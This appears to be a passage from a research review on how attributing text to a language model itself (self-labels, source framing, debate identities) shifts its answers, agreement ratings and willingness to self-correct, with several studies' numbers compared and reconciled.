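The effect of showing a model its own answer also depends on the model and on whether it receives contradicting advice. OpenAI's o1-preview changed 18% of visible answers and 43% of hidden ones. GPT-4o almost never changed a visible answer without advice. When advice contradicted its answer, it changed 84% of visible answers and 88% of hidden ones, so seeing its own answer made it only slightly less likely to change.

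In related work, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models leave errors uncorrected in their own output but correct errors that come from outside, and calls this a blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), citing Tsui, reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models. *Self-Correction Bench* reports 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

This may be because the models saw few training examples in which a writer stops to correct an earlier sentence, and may have little to do with a preference for their own text. In the benchmark, models were much more likely to write words that signal a correction when an error came from outside than when it was their own. Adding "But" or "However" after a model's own error often led the model to fix it.

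### Why the same label makes a model stay or switch

In the latitude experiment, a model kept an answer because it was labeled as the model's own. In *Who Flips?*, the same kind of label made models abandon their own answers. These results are compatible if the label adds weight to whatever text it is attached to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model holds an answer at odds of 4 to 1 and reads an argument that divides those odds by 3. The odds fall to 1.33 to 1, and the model keeps its answer. If labelling the argument as the model's own makes it divide the odds by 5, they fall to 0.8 to 1 and the model switches. If the answer is labelled as the model's own instead, and this raises the starting odds to 12 to 1, the unlabelled argument lowers them only to 4 to 1. The model then keeps its answer by a wider margin than it did without any label.

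In *Who Flips?*, the model's fresh answer is still in its own turn of the conversation, so it presumably already has some of this extra weight. The note gives the opposing argument a similar advantage. On this account, self-attribution doesn't make a model stubborn or easy to persuade in general.

Another explanation for the result in *Who Flips?* is that the note makes the model less confident in its first answer, without adding weight to the argument. If a model answers B and is then told that it once argued for C, it seems to have answered the same question in two ways, which is a reason to doubt B.

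The note misleadingly encourages this inference. According to the note, the model produced the reasoning when "asked the same question", but the researchers had told the model which option to defend. A model that reads the note could reasonably conclude that it had considered the question freely and chosen C. A more accurate note would describe the text as an argument the model wrote for an assigned side. If the extra flips disappeared with that wording, their cause would be apparent inconsistency rather than authorship.

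This matters for counter-attitudinal essays because the context normally includes the assignment as well as the essay. An essay is weaker evidence of the model's own view when the context shows that the model was told to argue for that position. The 7-point average from *Who Flips?* may therefore overstate how much a label would add in an essay experiment like that of Lehr and colleagues.

### When the label has no effect or the opposite one

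Models don't always give more weight to text labeled as their own than to text labeled as someone else's. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied debates in which several models exchange answers and then revise them. Models sometimes clung to their own earlier answers, but far more often they followed their peers uncritically. Both tendencies weakened when the researchers removed the labels showing which answer was the model's own.

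This seems to conflict with Wang and Koch's ranking, in which another AI had the least influence, but the settings differ. A peer in a debate actively disagrees with the model, whereas Wang and Koch's other AI is only a name attached to a number. A model can tend to favor its own past answers and still change its answer when a peer objects.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) provides the clearest case of a label that lowered agreement. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 short opinion statements on each of 24 subjects, including vaccination mandates, media freedom and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It rated each statement once without a source and nine times with different sources, such as "a person from China"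 or one of the four models by name.

Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements that the prompt attributed to them, whether or not they had written those statements, while o3-mini agreed slightly more. The effect also varied by subject. Mistral's agreement with statements about the origin of COVID-19 averaged 98.3% when they were labeled as its own and about 95% when they were labeled as another model's. DeepSeek agreed less with statements about information policy and international politics when they were labeled as its own.

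In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement Grok 2 had written in favour of Taiwan's independence at 50% when the prompt gave no source. When the prompt falsely named DeepSeek as the author, the rating fell to 0%, with the explanation that the statement contradicted the One-China policy.

This is evidence against the idea that a model favours anything labelled as its own, but it is limited evidence about self-attribution because the model may not have connected the label with itself. The prompt described the author as "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China" and never said "you wrote this". In the name experiments by Lehr and colleagues, GPT-4o showed almost no preference for its own name through the API until the prompt included a line stating the model's identity.

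The description also named a country, which probably explains most of the result on Taiwan. DeepSeek rated a similar statement at 85% when Germani and Spitale attributed it to "a person", and again at 0% when they attributed it to "a person from China". Across all the statements on international politics, attributing them to a person from China lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 24 points. Germani and Spitale suggest that the model infers what someone from that country would be expected to think and rates the statement lower if it doesn't fit.

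Some of the small overall drop may come from attributing a statement to any AI, not specifically to the model itself, because three of the models also agreed slightly less, by 0.3 to 0.9 points, when the source was an unnamed language model. The models' average agreement was also already above 90% without a source, which left little room for a label to raise it.

### Instruction, expertise or ownership?

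A sentence such as "Note that your previous answer was 3" could work as an instruction to answer 3 again. Wang and Koch also tested a line that told the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted rating 85% of the time after that line and 12% after the line about its own previous answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 54% and 19%. In these two models, then, the self-label did not have the effect of an instruction.

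In GPT-4o, the rates were 76% after the instruction and 90% after the self-label. These are close enough that the model could have been treating both lines as requests, and its dependence on the words "Note that" also suggests this. The large effects in older models may therefore be partly due to compliance. However, the instruction is an odd comparison, because it asked models only to consider a position, and a model that adopts the position 85% of the time is doing more than the instruction asked.

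The label could also work as a claim of expertise, by telling the model that the argument comes from a system it may consider competent, but two results count against this explanation. If it were right, crediting another capable AI should have a similar effect. On the 20 moral dilemmas that Wang and Koch used to test the wording, GPT-4o adopted the planted rating 81% of the time when the line credited GPT-4o itself, compared with 13% when it credited another AI and 11% when it named no one. In the latitude experiment, an answer from a model of similar size did not draw Gemma's answers toward it.

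Both of those experiments used answers without arguments, and expertise may matter more when there is an argument to assess. *Who Flips?* doesn't test this, because it only compares a note saying the model wrote the argument with no note. The extra flips could come from the claim that the model wrote the argument, from the claim that some AI did, or from the extra sentence drawing attention to it. The control suggested earlier for essays, a note of the same length crediting another author, would separate the first explanation from the other two if that author were an AI.
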